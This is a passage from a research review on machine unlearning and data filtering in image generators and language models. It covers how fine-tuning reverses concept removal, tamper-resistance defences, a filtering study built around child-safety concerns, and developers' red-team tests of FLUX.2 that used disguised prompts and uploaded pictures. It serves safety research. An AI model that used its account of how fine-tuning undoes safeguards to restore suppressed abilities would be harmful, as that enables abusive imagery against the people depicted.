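*Towards Irreversible Machine Unlearning for Diffusion Models* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) argues that many methods are easy to reverse because their training never converges. The unlearning loss pushes the weights away from the original solution while the retention loss pulls them back, so the weights stop somewhere in between. Further training on harmless pictures removes the unlearning loss and lets the weights return.

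DiMUM trains the model to memorise replacements for the target concept. It pairs prompts for the target with pictures of something else, and applies the ordinary denoising loss to these pairs and to retained pictures. The model can minimise both losses at once. Fine-tuning on similar harmless pictures then produces only small gradients, because the model already fits them. This argument does not apply to fine-tuning on very different pictures, for which the weights after unlearning may be far from the best solution.

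Yuan and colleagues made a small CIFAR-10 generator unlearn classes and then trained it further on the retained classes. The table gives the highest percentage of pictures in which a classifier recognised the unlearned class during that further training.

| Unlearned class | SalUn | DiMUM |
|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | 18.7% | 2.8% |
| Car | 37.3% | 3.2% |
| Bird | 53.7% | 16.6% |
| Cat | 81.3% | 25.2% |
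| Deer | 65.7% | 21.7% |

They also unlearned Van Gogh's style from a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5. After 2,000 steps of unlearning, later training restored the style in 98 per cent of pictures with ESD, 39 per cent with SalUn and 2 per cent with DiMUM. SalUn's figure was 78 per cent after 1,000 steps of unlearning and 9 per cent after 5,000, so some methods may look fragile partly because researchers stopped the unlearning early.

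DiMUM's unlearning loss is essentially that of the simpler version of Concept Ablation, which Kumari and colleagues found slower to train than their main version. However, they compared the two before any further fine-tuning. Yuan and colleagues found that further training almost completely reversed the standard version of Concept Ablation, so the simpler version's loss may have had an advantage that the original comparison could not measure.

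### Making relearning slower

Instead of trying to prevent relearning, Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, tried to slow it down. Their measure adds up the model's remaining error on the forgotten data at each step of relearning, so a higher total means slower recovery:

$$D=\sum_{t=0}^{K}\left[\Phi(\theta_t)-\Phi(\theta_{\text{best}})\right]$$

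Here $\Phi$ is the error, $\theta_t$ are the weights after $t$ steps and $\theta_{\text{best}}$ are the weights that best fit the forgotten data. To raise this total, Tran and Woo use gradient ascent and mix in a small amount of random initial weights at every step. If each step keeps 99 per cent of the current weights, about 37 per cent of the original weights' contribution is left after 100 steps, apart from what training on retained data restores.

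Their theory assumes that the loss is convex, so it has no misleading local minima, and that relearning uses plain gradient descent. Under these assumptions, the upper limit on the relearning delay increases with the loss on the forgotten data and with how unevenly that loss curves. Raising this limit allows a longer delay but doesn't guarantee one.

The method delayed relearning in image classifiers trained by gradient descent. For Stable Diffusion, Tran and Woo had to use Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight, and the method shortened the delay instead. Adding both of its components lowered the delay score from 538.0 to 517.2 for ESD and from 530.4 to 506.5 for SalUn. The same additions improved the results before relearning, cutting SalUn's nudity score from 0.50 to 0.25. Tran and Woo attribute the reversal to Adam, which is plausible because Adam compensates for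 much of the uneven curvature that slows gradient descent, but the model and the task had also changed.

### Defences for language models

Several of the same ideas have been developed for language models. The closest parallel to ResAlign is Booster, which estimates how much one step of harmful fine-tuning would weaken a model's safety and trains against that effect. Li and colleagues note that Booster uses the one-step gradient approximation that they replaced. Tamper-resistant training (TAR) also trains the model against simulated attacks. According to *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026), it aims to keep open-weight models safe under adversarial fine-tuning. All three methods address the same two-level problem, in which the developer chooses weights by their quality after someone else has trained them further. They differ in what counts as harm and in how they approximate the gradient.

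GIFT took its noise term directly from RepNoise, a language-model defence. *SLDR* (2026) describes RepNoise as reducing the information in harmful internal representations while leaving the model trainable on harmless tasks. The mathematics changes little between language models and image generators, because both have layers whose activations a loss can push towards noise.

Flatness has also led to methods in both fields. Sharpness-aware minimisation trains the weights to have a low loss even after the worst small change to them:

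$$\min_\theta\max_{\lVert\xi\rVert\leq\rho}L(\theta+\xi)$$

This is adversarial training that changes the weights instead of the prompt. It is stricter than the average in ResAlign's analysis. In the example with curvatures of 4 and −4, the average change in loss is zero, but the worst step of length 0.1 still raises the loss by 0.02, so this objective would penalise that increase. *Beyond Superficial Unlearning* (2026) uses the technique to make unlearned hallucinations harder to relearn in language models that also process images. Earlier work applied it to text-only models, and *Mitigating Sequential Reappearance in Diffusion Data-Point Unlearning* (2026) cites that work.

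Invariance-based unlearning, by contrast, appears to have been tried only on language models. *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* (ICML 2025) adapts invariant risk minimisation, which trains models to work across different environments, by treating fine-tuning datasets as the environments. On WMDP, the method resisted later training on mathematics, paraphrase detection and sentiment analysis better than NPO and RMU. It needed only one fine-tuning dataset during unlearning, whereas ResAlign worked poorly until its simulation included varied data. Testing the invariance penalty on an image generator would show whether this difference comes from the method or from the kind of model.

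DiMUM has a counterpart in language models, where researchers use the ordinary loss to train a model to give wrong answers. However, such a model did badly in Deeb and Roger's retraining test, which was harder than DiMUM's because it used some of the unlearned facts and not only retained data. Still, the result suggests that reaching a new minimum does not by itself remove the old knowledge.

Distillation after unlearning goes further by replacing the weights. A student model starts from random or heavily perturbed weights and learns to imitate the unlearned model's outputs. Imitation can't teach the student a fact that the unlearned model still holds but that never affects its outputs. The student can still learn whatever the outputs reveal, so the first round of unlearning has to be thorough. For an image generator, the student would learn to match the unlearned model's noise predictions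 for retained concepts, using the same squared error as an ordinary retention term. The main drawback is the extra training, because a student that starts from random weights has to relearn everything else.

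## Evidence from models trained without the concept

Probe and fine-tuning studies of image generators usually lack a comparison model that never learned the target concept. The direct way to get one is training-data filtering, which means removing examples of the concept from the data and training a new model from scratch. This model is the natural baseline for unlearning, because comparing an unlearned model with it shows how far the unlearned model is from never having learned the concept.

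Rajan, Singh and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for ordinary prompts in *Pristine Models*. They trained one image generator on all 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and another on only the 131 dog-related classes. They then used UCE to make the first model unlearn the other 869. The last two columns of the table are for dog pictures. Prompt fit is scored from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

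| Model | Dogs drawn correctly | Other classes still drawn | Prompt fit | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All classes | 82% | 67% | 0.68 | 7.92 |
| Dogs only | 80% | 2% | 0.48 | 10.72 |
| All classes, then UCE | 79% | 7% | 0.31 | 12.43 |
| Pristine | 81% | 0% | 0.63 | 8.35 |

UCE kept the other classes out almost as well as the filtered model, but its dog pictures matched their prompts much less closely, so the edit did damage that filtering the data did not. Three other methods left the unwanted classes recognisable in 24 to 30 per cent of pictures. Unlearning 869 classes at once is an extreme test, and the gap between unlearning and filtering may be smaller for a single concept.

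Filtering also discards useful information about things like lighting and materials. Rajan and colleagues' method, Pristine, trains on everything but sends the names of restricted concepts through separate attention layers, which the developer later detaches. On CC12M, a larger web dataset, they restricted 11 categories, including weapons and copyrighted characters. The full model drew the restricted concept for 56.4 per cent of prompts that asked for one, Pristine for 13.3 per cent and the filtered model for 5.9 per cent. Restricted pictures that the labelling missed may explain part of the filtered model's figure, but a model can also produce things that were never in its training data.

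### Composition

Image generators can combine parts they have learned separately, an ability known as composition. *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023) studied it in small diffusion models trained on artificial pictures, and found that a model's success with a combination depends on the product of its success rates on the parts. If a model draws each of two parts correctly half the time, and the two are independent, it gets both right in 25 per cent of pictures. At 90 per cent for each part, it gets both right in 81 per cent. A new combination can therefore seem to appear suddenly even though the model learned the parts gradually.

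*Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) adds that the number of different combinations in the training data matters more for this ability than the number of pictures. Web datasets contain very many different combinations, so models trained on them should be good at producing new ones.

Even an exact match with a filtered model doesn't guarantee that an unlearned model is safe, because a filtered model may still be able to combine concepts it learned separately. Filtering out every picture of a harmful combination leaves its parts in the data. To block the combination, a developer also has to remove at least one of those parts, including its harmless uses.

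Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose developers filtered explicit pictures out of the training data, is an early example of the limits of filtering. Gandikota and colleagues ran a nudity detector on images generated from the I2P prompts. The count fell only from 796 for version 1.4 to 417 for version 2.0, while their own unlearned model, ESD, scored 134. An unlearned model can therefore produce a concept less often than a filtered one, which is evidence of stronger suppression but not of more complete removal. The comparison is rough, because the filter removed only pictures with high explicitness scores and version 2.0 also had a different text encoder. According to *Image-Perfect Imperfections* (2024), version 2.1 produced fewer sexual images from explicit requests but still produced some from prompts that only hinted at them.

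Even imperfect filtering may discourage misuse. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) counted 128 search results for sexual content linked to the version 2 models, compared with more than 179,000 for version 1. Users may also have avoided version 2 for other reasons.

### Filtering pictures of children

Child-safety organisations recommend removing pictures of children from training data that include adult sexual content, so that a model cannot combine the two. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested this policy in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*. Because testing it directly would be illegal and unethical, they used a harmless stand-in and asked human raters whether the generated pictures showed a child wearing glasses.

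Creţu and colleagues defined security by the time a determined person would need. A model is secure against a given strategy if

$$t_1+t_2\,Q\geq t_{\max}$$

where $t_1$ is the time needed to modify the model, $t_2$ is the time needed to make and check one picture, and $Q$ is the number of attempts that gives a high chance of success, here 95 per cent. The developer chooses $t_{\max}$, which could be many years. For a closed model, $Q$ has to be very large. For an open-weight model, modification has to take about as much effort as training a new model.

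The first obstacle was finding the pictures to remove. The researchers tested more than 20 detection methods that used the picture, the caption or both. The best one found 93.9 per cent of the pictures with children, but also flagged 35 per cent of those showing only adults. In a dataset of 2.3 billion pictures, 7 per cent of them with children, it would miss almost 10 million of the pictures with children.

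They then trained pairs of models, one with filtering and one without, on datasets of 2.3 million and 34.3 million pictures. Both models in a pair had the same starting weights, data order and training noise, so any difference between them should come from the filter. Filtering made the stand-in harder to produce, but a 95 per cent chance of producing it took at most 12 attempts, which corresponds to a success rate of at least 22 per cent per attempt. Filtering therefore gave closed models only limited protection, although a company could combine it with other safeguards.

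Fewer attempts were needed with the larger dataset, which Creţu and colleagues take as a sign that filtering would work even less well at commercial scale. This is plausible, but the larger dataset also contained only pictures with faces, and the filter caught a smaller share of the children in it.

For open-weight models, the researchers found no protection. After brief fine-tuning, the filtered models needed at most one more attempt than the unfiltered ones.

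A perfect detector would not have solved this problem. To simulate perfect filtering, Creţu and colleagues used Sprigatito, a Pokémon character that first appeared after Stable Diffusion 1.4 was trained. The model could not draw the character from its name or descriptions. After fine-tuning on pictures of it, the model drew Sprigatito wearing glasses in 87 of 100 pictures. An unlearned model that had completely lost a concept would be in the same position as Stable Diffusion 1.4 before the fine-tuning, so this is the clearest evidence that complete removal would not make an open-weight image generator safe.

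Filtering also affected harmless concepts that often appear with children. In one dataset, the filtered model had more trouble drawing playgrounds, and its pictures of women looked less like photographs. In both datasets, the mothers it drew looked older. A more precise filter removed some of these side effects but caused others. A standard measure of image quality hardly changed in most tests.

The main uncertainty is how closely the stand-in, a child wearing glasses, resembles abuse imagery. Creţu and colleagues acknowledge that abuse imagery is more complex and that models may handle the two differently. The Pokémon result depends less on that similarity, because it shows how easily a generator can learn something entirely absent from its training data.

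### Deep Ignorance

Filtering gave much better results in a language model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. Their strongest filter removed every document with at least two terms from a list, about 8 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training. The filtered models did much worse on WMDP's biosecurity questions, with no visible loss of unrelated abilities.

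The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the kind of text they had removed. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, over ten times more than models with the best safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia articles did not raise the filtered models' biosecurity scores, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a trained model's internal activity on dangerous text. Filtering therefore prevented the accidental return of dangerous knowledge, which is common after unlearning.

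Like image generators, the filtered language models could use missing information once someone supplied it. They answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking reduced this ability, but no defence withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied passages.

O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not much training, since anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They think good data would be harder to get. Collecting text on a hazardous subject could take tens of thousands of dollars and expert help, whereas pictures of many unwanted visual concepts are easy to find.

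### Later work on filtered language models

Later studies had less uniform results. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. When they removed individual medical words and phrases from the training data, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. When they removed whole documents instead, the fraction was about 1/30.

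They also measured how much medical text each model needed to match the unfiltered model. The model trained without medical words needed 13 times as much as a model unlearned with RMU, but the model trained without medical documents needed only 1.5 times as much. On this measure, document filtering was only slightly more durable than unlearning.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) found even weaker resistance. With document filtering alone, a model with 1 billion parameters caught up after about 100,000 tokens of medical text, 3,000 times fewer than the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood. Adding regular steps of gradient ascent on medical text throughout the original training raised the number of tokens needed to 2.09 million. Applying RMU to the filtered model after training raised it only to 150,000.

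These results do not contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because the tests measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi stopped training when the filtered model predicted medical papers as well as the unfiltered one. A model can get much better at this by learning the papers' vocabulary and format, which would not be enough to answer questions about specific facts. Their model was also smaller and had much less original training.

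*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that filtering was also fairly easy to reverse in models trained on protein sequences, so filtering can fail outside image models too.

### Why the results differ

One likely reason is that a few pictures can teach a visual concept. In *Opt-In Art*, Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) trained an image generator on photographs after removing almost all artwork from the data. They then taught it the styles of 17 painters from an average of 22 paintings each. People preferred its version of a style 76 per cent of the time over that of Stable Diffusion 1.4 prompted with the painter's name. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, fine-tuned on more than 24,000 documents.

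The pictures a filter misses can also matter, even if there are few of them. Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) estimated in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?* that Stable Diffusion starts to imitate a particular face or art style after 200 to 600 training pictures. Creţu and colleagues' filtered datasets still contained an estimated 9,800 and 519,000 pictures of children. The threshold for a broad category may be different, but even the smaller of these counts is about 16 times the upper estimate of 600.

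The amount of connected knowledge a task requires may also matter. To draw a new character, a model has to learn only one appearance, because it can already draw fur, eyes and glasses. A hazardous skill takes many separate facts. If a task needs 20 facts and a model has a 90 per cent chance of getting each one right, it has only a 12 per cent chance of getting them all right. O'Brien and colleagues similarly suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small part of the data, but not for general tendencies such as toxic language. However, WMDP tests one fact at a time, so the difficulty of combining facts cannot explain the low scores in *Deep Ignorance*. The number of facts might explain them, because fine-tuning has to restore a whole field rather than a single fact.

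Differences in test design probably exaggerate the contrast. Creţu and colleagues counted how many attempts it took to get one successful picture, while O'Brien and colleagues averaged results over about a thousand questions. A model that succeeds 22 per cent of the time looks unsafe on the first measure but seems to lack the knowledge on the second. In the Pokémon test, the model was also fine-tuned on exactly what it would have to draw, while general biology papers may not contain the answer to a given question.

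### A test that could separate the explanations

Researchers could separate these explanations by using the same harmless subject in both kinds of model. For example, they could remove all birds from the training data of an image generator and a language model, then fine-tune each on increasing amounts of material about either one species or 500. The image generator would have to draw the species, and the language model would have to describe them. The share of the lost ability that returns after $n$ examples is

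$$R(n)=\frac{F(n)-F(0)}{U-F(0)}$$

where $F(n)$ is the filtered model's score after $n$ examples and $U$ is the unfiltered model's score. If the scores are 5 per cent before fine-tuning, 45 per cent after it and 85 per cent for the unfiltered model, half of the ability has returned.

If models simply learn more efficiently from pictures than from text, the image generator should need fewer examples per species than the language model, whether it is learning one species or 500. Both models should learn one species quickly and 500 slowly if the amount of knowledge matters instead. Scoring both models on their average result, and again on their best of several attempts, would show how much of the difference between them comes from the scoring method.

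Adding models that had learned about birds and then unlearned them would also show how much faster these models relearn birds than the filtered models learn them. The main obstacle is cost, since each filtered model needs its own training run. Verma and colleagues put the cost of finding the imitation threshold of one common concept this way at about $10 million, so they estimated the threshold from existing models instead. Smaller models would make the experiment affordable, but the results might not hold for large ones.

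## Evidence from released image generators

In nearly all experiments so far, researchers did the unlearning themselves, usually on old versions of Stable Diffusion. Some companies also report suppressing unsafe concepts in the weights of new image generators before releasing them. These companies publish far less detail than researchers do, and most of the evidence on how well the suppression works comes from them.

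### What developers report doing

Stability AI, the company behind the later versions of Stable Diffusion, published a summary of its safety work from April 2024 to April 2025. It filters its training data, then applies fine-tuning and "safety LoRAs" to the trained model. If it finds a harmful ability in testing, it fine-tunes the model again before release. A safety LoRA protects an open-weight model only if the developer merges it into the released weights, because users can leave out a separate add-on.

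Civitai, a platform that hosts models made by other people, reported using a published unlearning method called semi-permeable membranes, which are small adapters designed to erase concepts. It had applied them to the models it runs on its own servers and was still working on extending them to every model it hosts. *Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025) collected this account and those of other companies for Thorn, a child-safety organisation, which did not audit the answers.

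Other companies are vaguer about whether they suppress unsafe concepts in the model's weights. OpenAI told Thorn that it uses post-training (further training of a finished model) on all its generators, but it described its filters in much more detail. Google mentioned "model guardrails" without specifying whether they are part of the model. Runway makes image and video generators, and its *Our Approach to Child Safety* (McDowell, 2026) describes filtered data, tests before release and several checks on user submissions, but does not mention suppression in the weights.

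| Company | Reported change to the weights | Other safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Black Forest Labs | Several rounds of targeted fine-tuning | Filters on data, prompts, uploads and outputs |
| Stability AI | Fine-tuning and safety LoRAs | Filters on data, prompts and uploads |
| Civitai | Concept-erasing adapters, on its own servers | Checks on prompts and outputs |
| OpenAI | Post-training, with no method named | Filters on data, prompts, uploads and outputs |
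| Google | Unspecified guardrails | Filters on data, prompts and uploads |
| Runway | None described | Filters on data and uploads, classifiers for abuse attempts |

Black Forest Labs and Stability AI have the most to gain from changing the weights, because both release models that people can run without the company's filters. Neither names the unlearning method it uses, so laboratory results for ESD or UCE are weak evidence of how their models would behave.

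### Black Forest Labs' tests of FLUX.2

Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (February 2026) gives the most detailed account of suppression in a released image generator. It covers FLUX.2, the company's family of five open-weight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters.

The company first removed several categories of nude and pornographic pictures from the training data, along with known child abuse images. It worked with the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a UK charity, to find the abuse images. According to IWF (2025), members can use its list of more than 2.7 million digital fingerprints of known abuse images and videos. Such a list cannot identify material that nobody has reported yet.

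The company then fine-tuned the models over several rounds to make them resist producing child sexual abuse imagery or sexual pictures of real people made without their consent, whether from a prompt or by altering an uploaded photograph. It describes this as "suppressing certain concepts in the trained model", a more modest claim than removing them.

Black Forest Labs hired an outside company, Cinder, to attack the models at early, intermediate and final stages of development. Cinder used about 3,800 prompts, including direct requests for prohibited content, disguised requests and prompts with uploaded pictures. Human reviewers classified the results and recorded how a model avoided a violation, for instance by ignoring the request, cropping the picture or obscuring part of it.

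The fine-tuning reduced violations by 77 to 98 per cent compared with earlier versions of the same models. The released models also had less than a tenth as many violations as other popular open-weight generators. The smallest FLUX.2 models, which the company expects people to run most often on their own computers, had the fewest.

These improvements are large, but they are all relative, so they don't show how often the models still fail. Reductions of 77 and 98 per cent would leave failure rates of 11.5 and 1 per cent if an earlier version had failed on 50 per cent of the prompts, but about 1.2 and 0.1 per cent if it had failed on 5 per cent. The company's comparison with its competitors has the same limitation, because it gives every model's failure rate as a fraction of the worst model's.

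The number of prompts per model also matters, but it is unclear from the published account. If a model had no failures in 3,800 independent attempts, the 95 per cent upper limit on its failure rate for similar prompts would be about 0.08 per cent. With 380 attempts, the limit would be about 0.8 per cent. Cinder tested some competing models only on text prompts because they could not edit pictures, so their failure rates are not strictly comparable with those of models tested both ways.

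Black Forest Labs commissioned the tests and published the results. It also published ratings of each model's general quality, but no results for harmless subjects, such as swimmers or medical illustrations, that are close to the suppressed ones. In laboratory studies, unlearning damaged images of those subjects most.

The most important gap in the tests, which Black Forest Labs acknowledges, is that they could not directly measure whether the safeguards survive later fine-tuning. The company says only that it expects them to be harder to circumvent than those of other models. That may be true, but in laboratory tests even harmless fine-tuning reversed much of the effect of several unlearning methods. Fine-tuning is also one of the main uses for which the company released one of the five models. Its model card, *FLUX.2 klein base 4B*, recommends the model as ideal for fine-tuning and LoRA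 training, and the model was downloaded 229,349 times in a month.

The company also argues that ordinary moderation can stop almost all the remaining violations, but this depends on whoever runs the model applying it. The company requires filters or manual review in its licence for the 9-billion-parameter versions, but only encourages them for the 4-billion-parameter versions.

Black Forest Labs had used a similar process for FLUX.1 Kontext, an earlier image-editing model. According to the company's account, which NVIDIA hosts, outside testers examined 21 versions during development. The company also said it might randomly check whether known operators had filters in place. It cannot do this for people who download a model and use it privately.

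### What the company published for FLUX 3

FLUX 3 learns from pictures, video and audio together. Black Forest Labs announced the model in July in *FLUX 3* (2026) and promised an early-access phase for each new capability that would include "rigorous safety-testing".

EU law also required Black Forest Labs to publish a summary of its training data. The summary, *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), describes the company's pictures and video as safety-filtered. On illegal content, it mentions only preprocessing, removal of duplicates and filtering, and refers readers to the company's general policy. Black Forest Labs' *Responsible AI Development Policy* adds that the company reduces unsafe behaviour "through various post-training techniques", without naming them.

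AIAL's *FLUX.3* (2026), an independent evaluation of the summary, gave it a B for transparency and a C for usefulness. The part on data processing, which covers illegal content, scored 16.67 out of 100 for completeness. These results rate the paperwork rather than the model, since the EU form covers data and has no place for safety test results.

Black Forest Labs released a smaller open-weight version in October. Its announcement, *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026), advertised a base model built for fine-tuning, with LoRA support from the first day. In December, the company's *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (2026) offered businesses licences to fine-tune the weights on their own data. The FLUX.2 results do not carry over to these models, which were trained differently. Resistance to fine-tuning matters at least as much for them, because customisation is again a main selling point.

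### Modified models in circulation

Independent studies show that such customisation is common, including for harmful purposes. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) searched two large hosting platforms for modified image generators designed to depict real, identifiable people. By December 2024 they had found almost 35,000, which had been downloaded nearly 15 million times. Of about 2,000 they examined individually, 96 per cent depicted women. Most were LoRA add-ons, which people can train on a consumer computer with a small number of pictures.

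Not all of these models were for sexual images. On the platform that hosted most of them, 14.5 per cent were tagged "sexy" and fewer than 1 per cent had an explicitly sexual tag. But the platform prohibited sexual pictures of real people, so uploaders had a reason to avoid sexual tags. Hawkins and colleagues generated no pictures, for ethical reasons, and could not tell what users did with the models.

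The study's figures show that fine-tuning is a routine use of open-weight generators, so a test that leaves it out misses much of what happens after release. The figures are not evidence that unlearning failed, because they end more than a year before Black Forest Labs published its FLUX.2 results, and the study did not examine which original models had safeguards in their weights.

The platforms' rules had gaps. One prohibited content depicting people without their explicit consent but still hosted almost 200 such models. The other restricted the sample pictures that uploaders displayed, but did not clearly prohibit a model that could make sexual pictures of a real person if its samples were acceptable. Civitai later told Thorn that it had banned tools designed to undress people. It had also removed 258 models optimised to produce child abuse imagery and blocked 380 attempts to upload one.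 It did not yet test models for this ability before hosting them, and relied partly on reports from users.

A model can stay in circulation after a platform removes it. *Monet* (2026), a study of open image generators tailored to harmful uses, found that the original platforms had already banned about 12 per cent of such models in one public archive. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026) explains that developers cannot directly track a model once someone downloads it, so they have to rely on indirect signals, such as download counts and watermarks in shared pictures.

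*From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) examined sexual images and videos made without consent on one online forum. Open-weight models without effective safeguards dominated, with one family accounting for 42.4 per cent of the images and one video model for 66.5 per cent of the videos. *Video Deepfake Abuse* similarly found that a few open-weight models accounted for most of the activity in the sexual video communities it studied. If misuse is this concentrated, safeguards in a few popular models could reduce it considerably, though users might switch to other models or keep using old copies.

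The forum study also found that video generators can work from one photograph of the victim, without a model trained on that person. Unlearning people's names would not prevent this. Suppressing sexual content when the model edits an uploaded picture might, so Cinder's tests with uploaded pictures were an important addition to the text prompts that most unlearning studies use.

### Legal duties and lawful testing

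Hawkins and colleagues summarised the law as it stood in early 2025. The EU's AI Act required providers to make synthetic media identifiable, for example with watermarks, and its Digital Services Act required platforms to handle requests to take down illegal content. The UK's Online Safety Act prohibited sharing sexual deepfakes, and the government was planning to make creating them a crime too. Several US states had their own rules on AI-generated intimate images. As Hawkins and colleagues describe them, these rules applied to labelling, sharing or making pictures, and none required a developer to suppress a concept in a model's weights. The law was already changing, so their summary is not a complete guide to current duties.

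The AI Act also affects what developers do before release. The European Commission's form for training-data summaries describes measures against illegal content as "advisable" when the data are likely to contain it. Mistral AI, a French developer, told Thorn that the Act makes assessing models a legal requirement. A developer that must assess a model can still choose between unlearning, filters and other safeguards. Mistral relied on Black Forest Labs for image generation, and Portnoff and Simpson noted that Mistral had not yet confirmed what safeguards its supplier used.

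Testing for child abuse imagery raises a legal problem because the test itself could produce an illegal picture. Meta told Thorn that US federal law prohibits creating such material, or trying to, even to test a safety system, and that this limits what Meta can check. Google and Runway say they test only as far as the law permits. *Safety by Design for Generative AI*, a conference presentation (Portnoff, 2025), listed legal ambiguity about adversarial testing of images and video among the main obstacles to assessing models.

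Stability AI tests all its models with prompts for adult nudity and sexual activity as a substitute for prompts for child abuse imagery. It reported finding no problems related to child abuse imagery in any of them. The substitute is reasonable if a model that refuses adult nudity also refuses abuse imagery, but nobody can confirm that without testing for abuse imagery directly. A UK police unit also tested Stable Diffusion 3 before its release and could not get it to produce abuse imagery. This is more direct evidence, but Stability AI's summary doesn't include the number of attempts, so the result can't be used to put an upper limit on the failure rate.

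Cinder's reviewers, by contrast, classified pictures directly as potential abuse imagery. Black Forest Labs does not explain the legal arrangements for this work, which other developers and independent researchers would need to know before repeating it.

### Released language models

Developers of language models report similar training but do not always call it unlearning. Meta told Thorn that it fine-tunes its models to correct problems found in child-safety tests. Mistral said it chooses between training the model further and using safeguards elsewhere in the system. Anthropic passes its test results to the teams that fine-tune its models and build its safeguards.

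Such training could teach a model to refuse a request while leaving the relevant knowledge intact, which would make it suppression. These accounts cover only child safety, so they do not show whether the same companies use unlearning for other purposes, such as removing hazardous knowledge of biology. A developer could also use an unlearning method such as NPO and publicly describe it as safety fine-tuning. Outsiders would need the training objective, or the model's weights before and after training, to tell which it had used.
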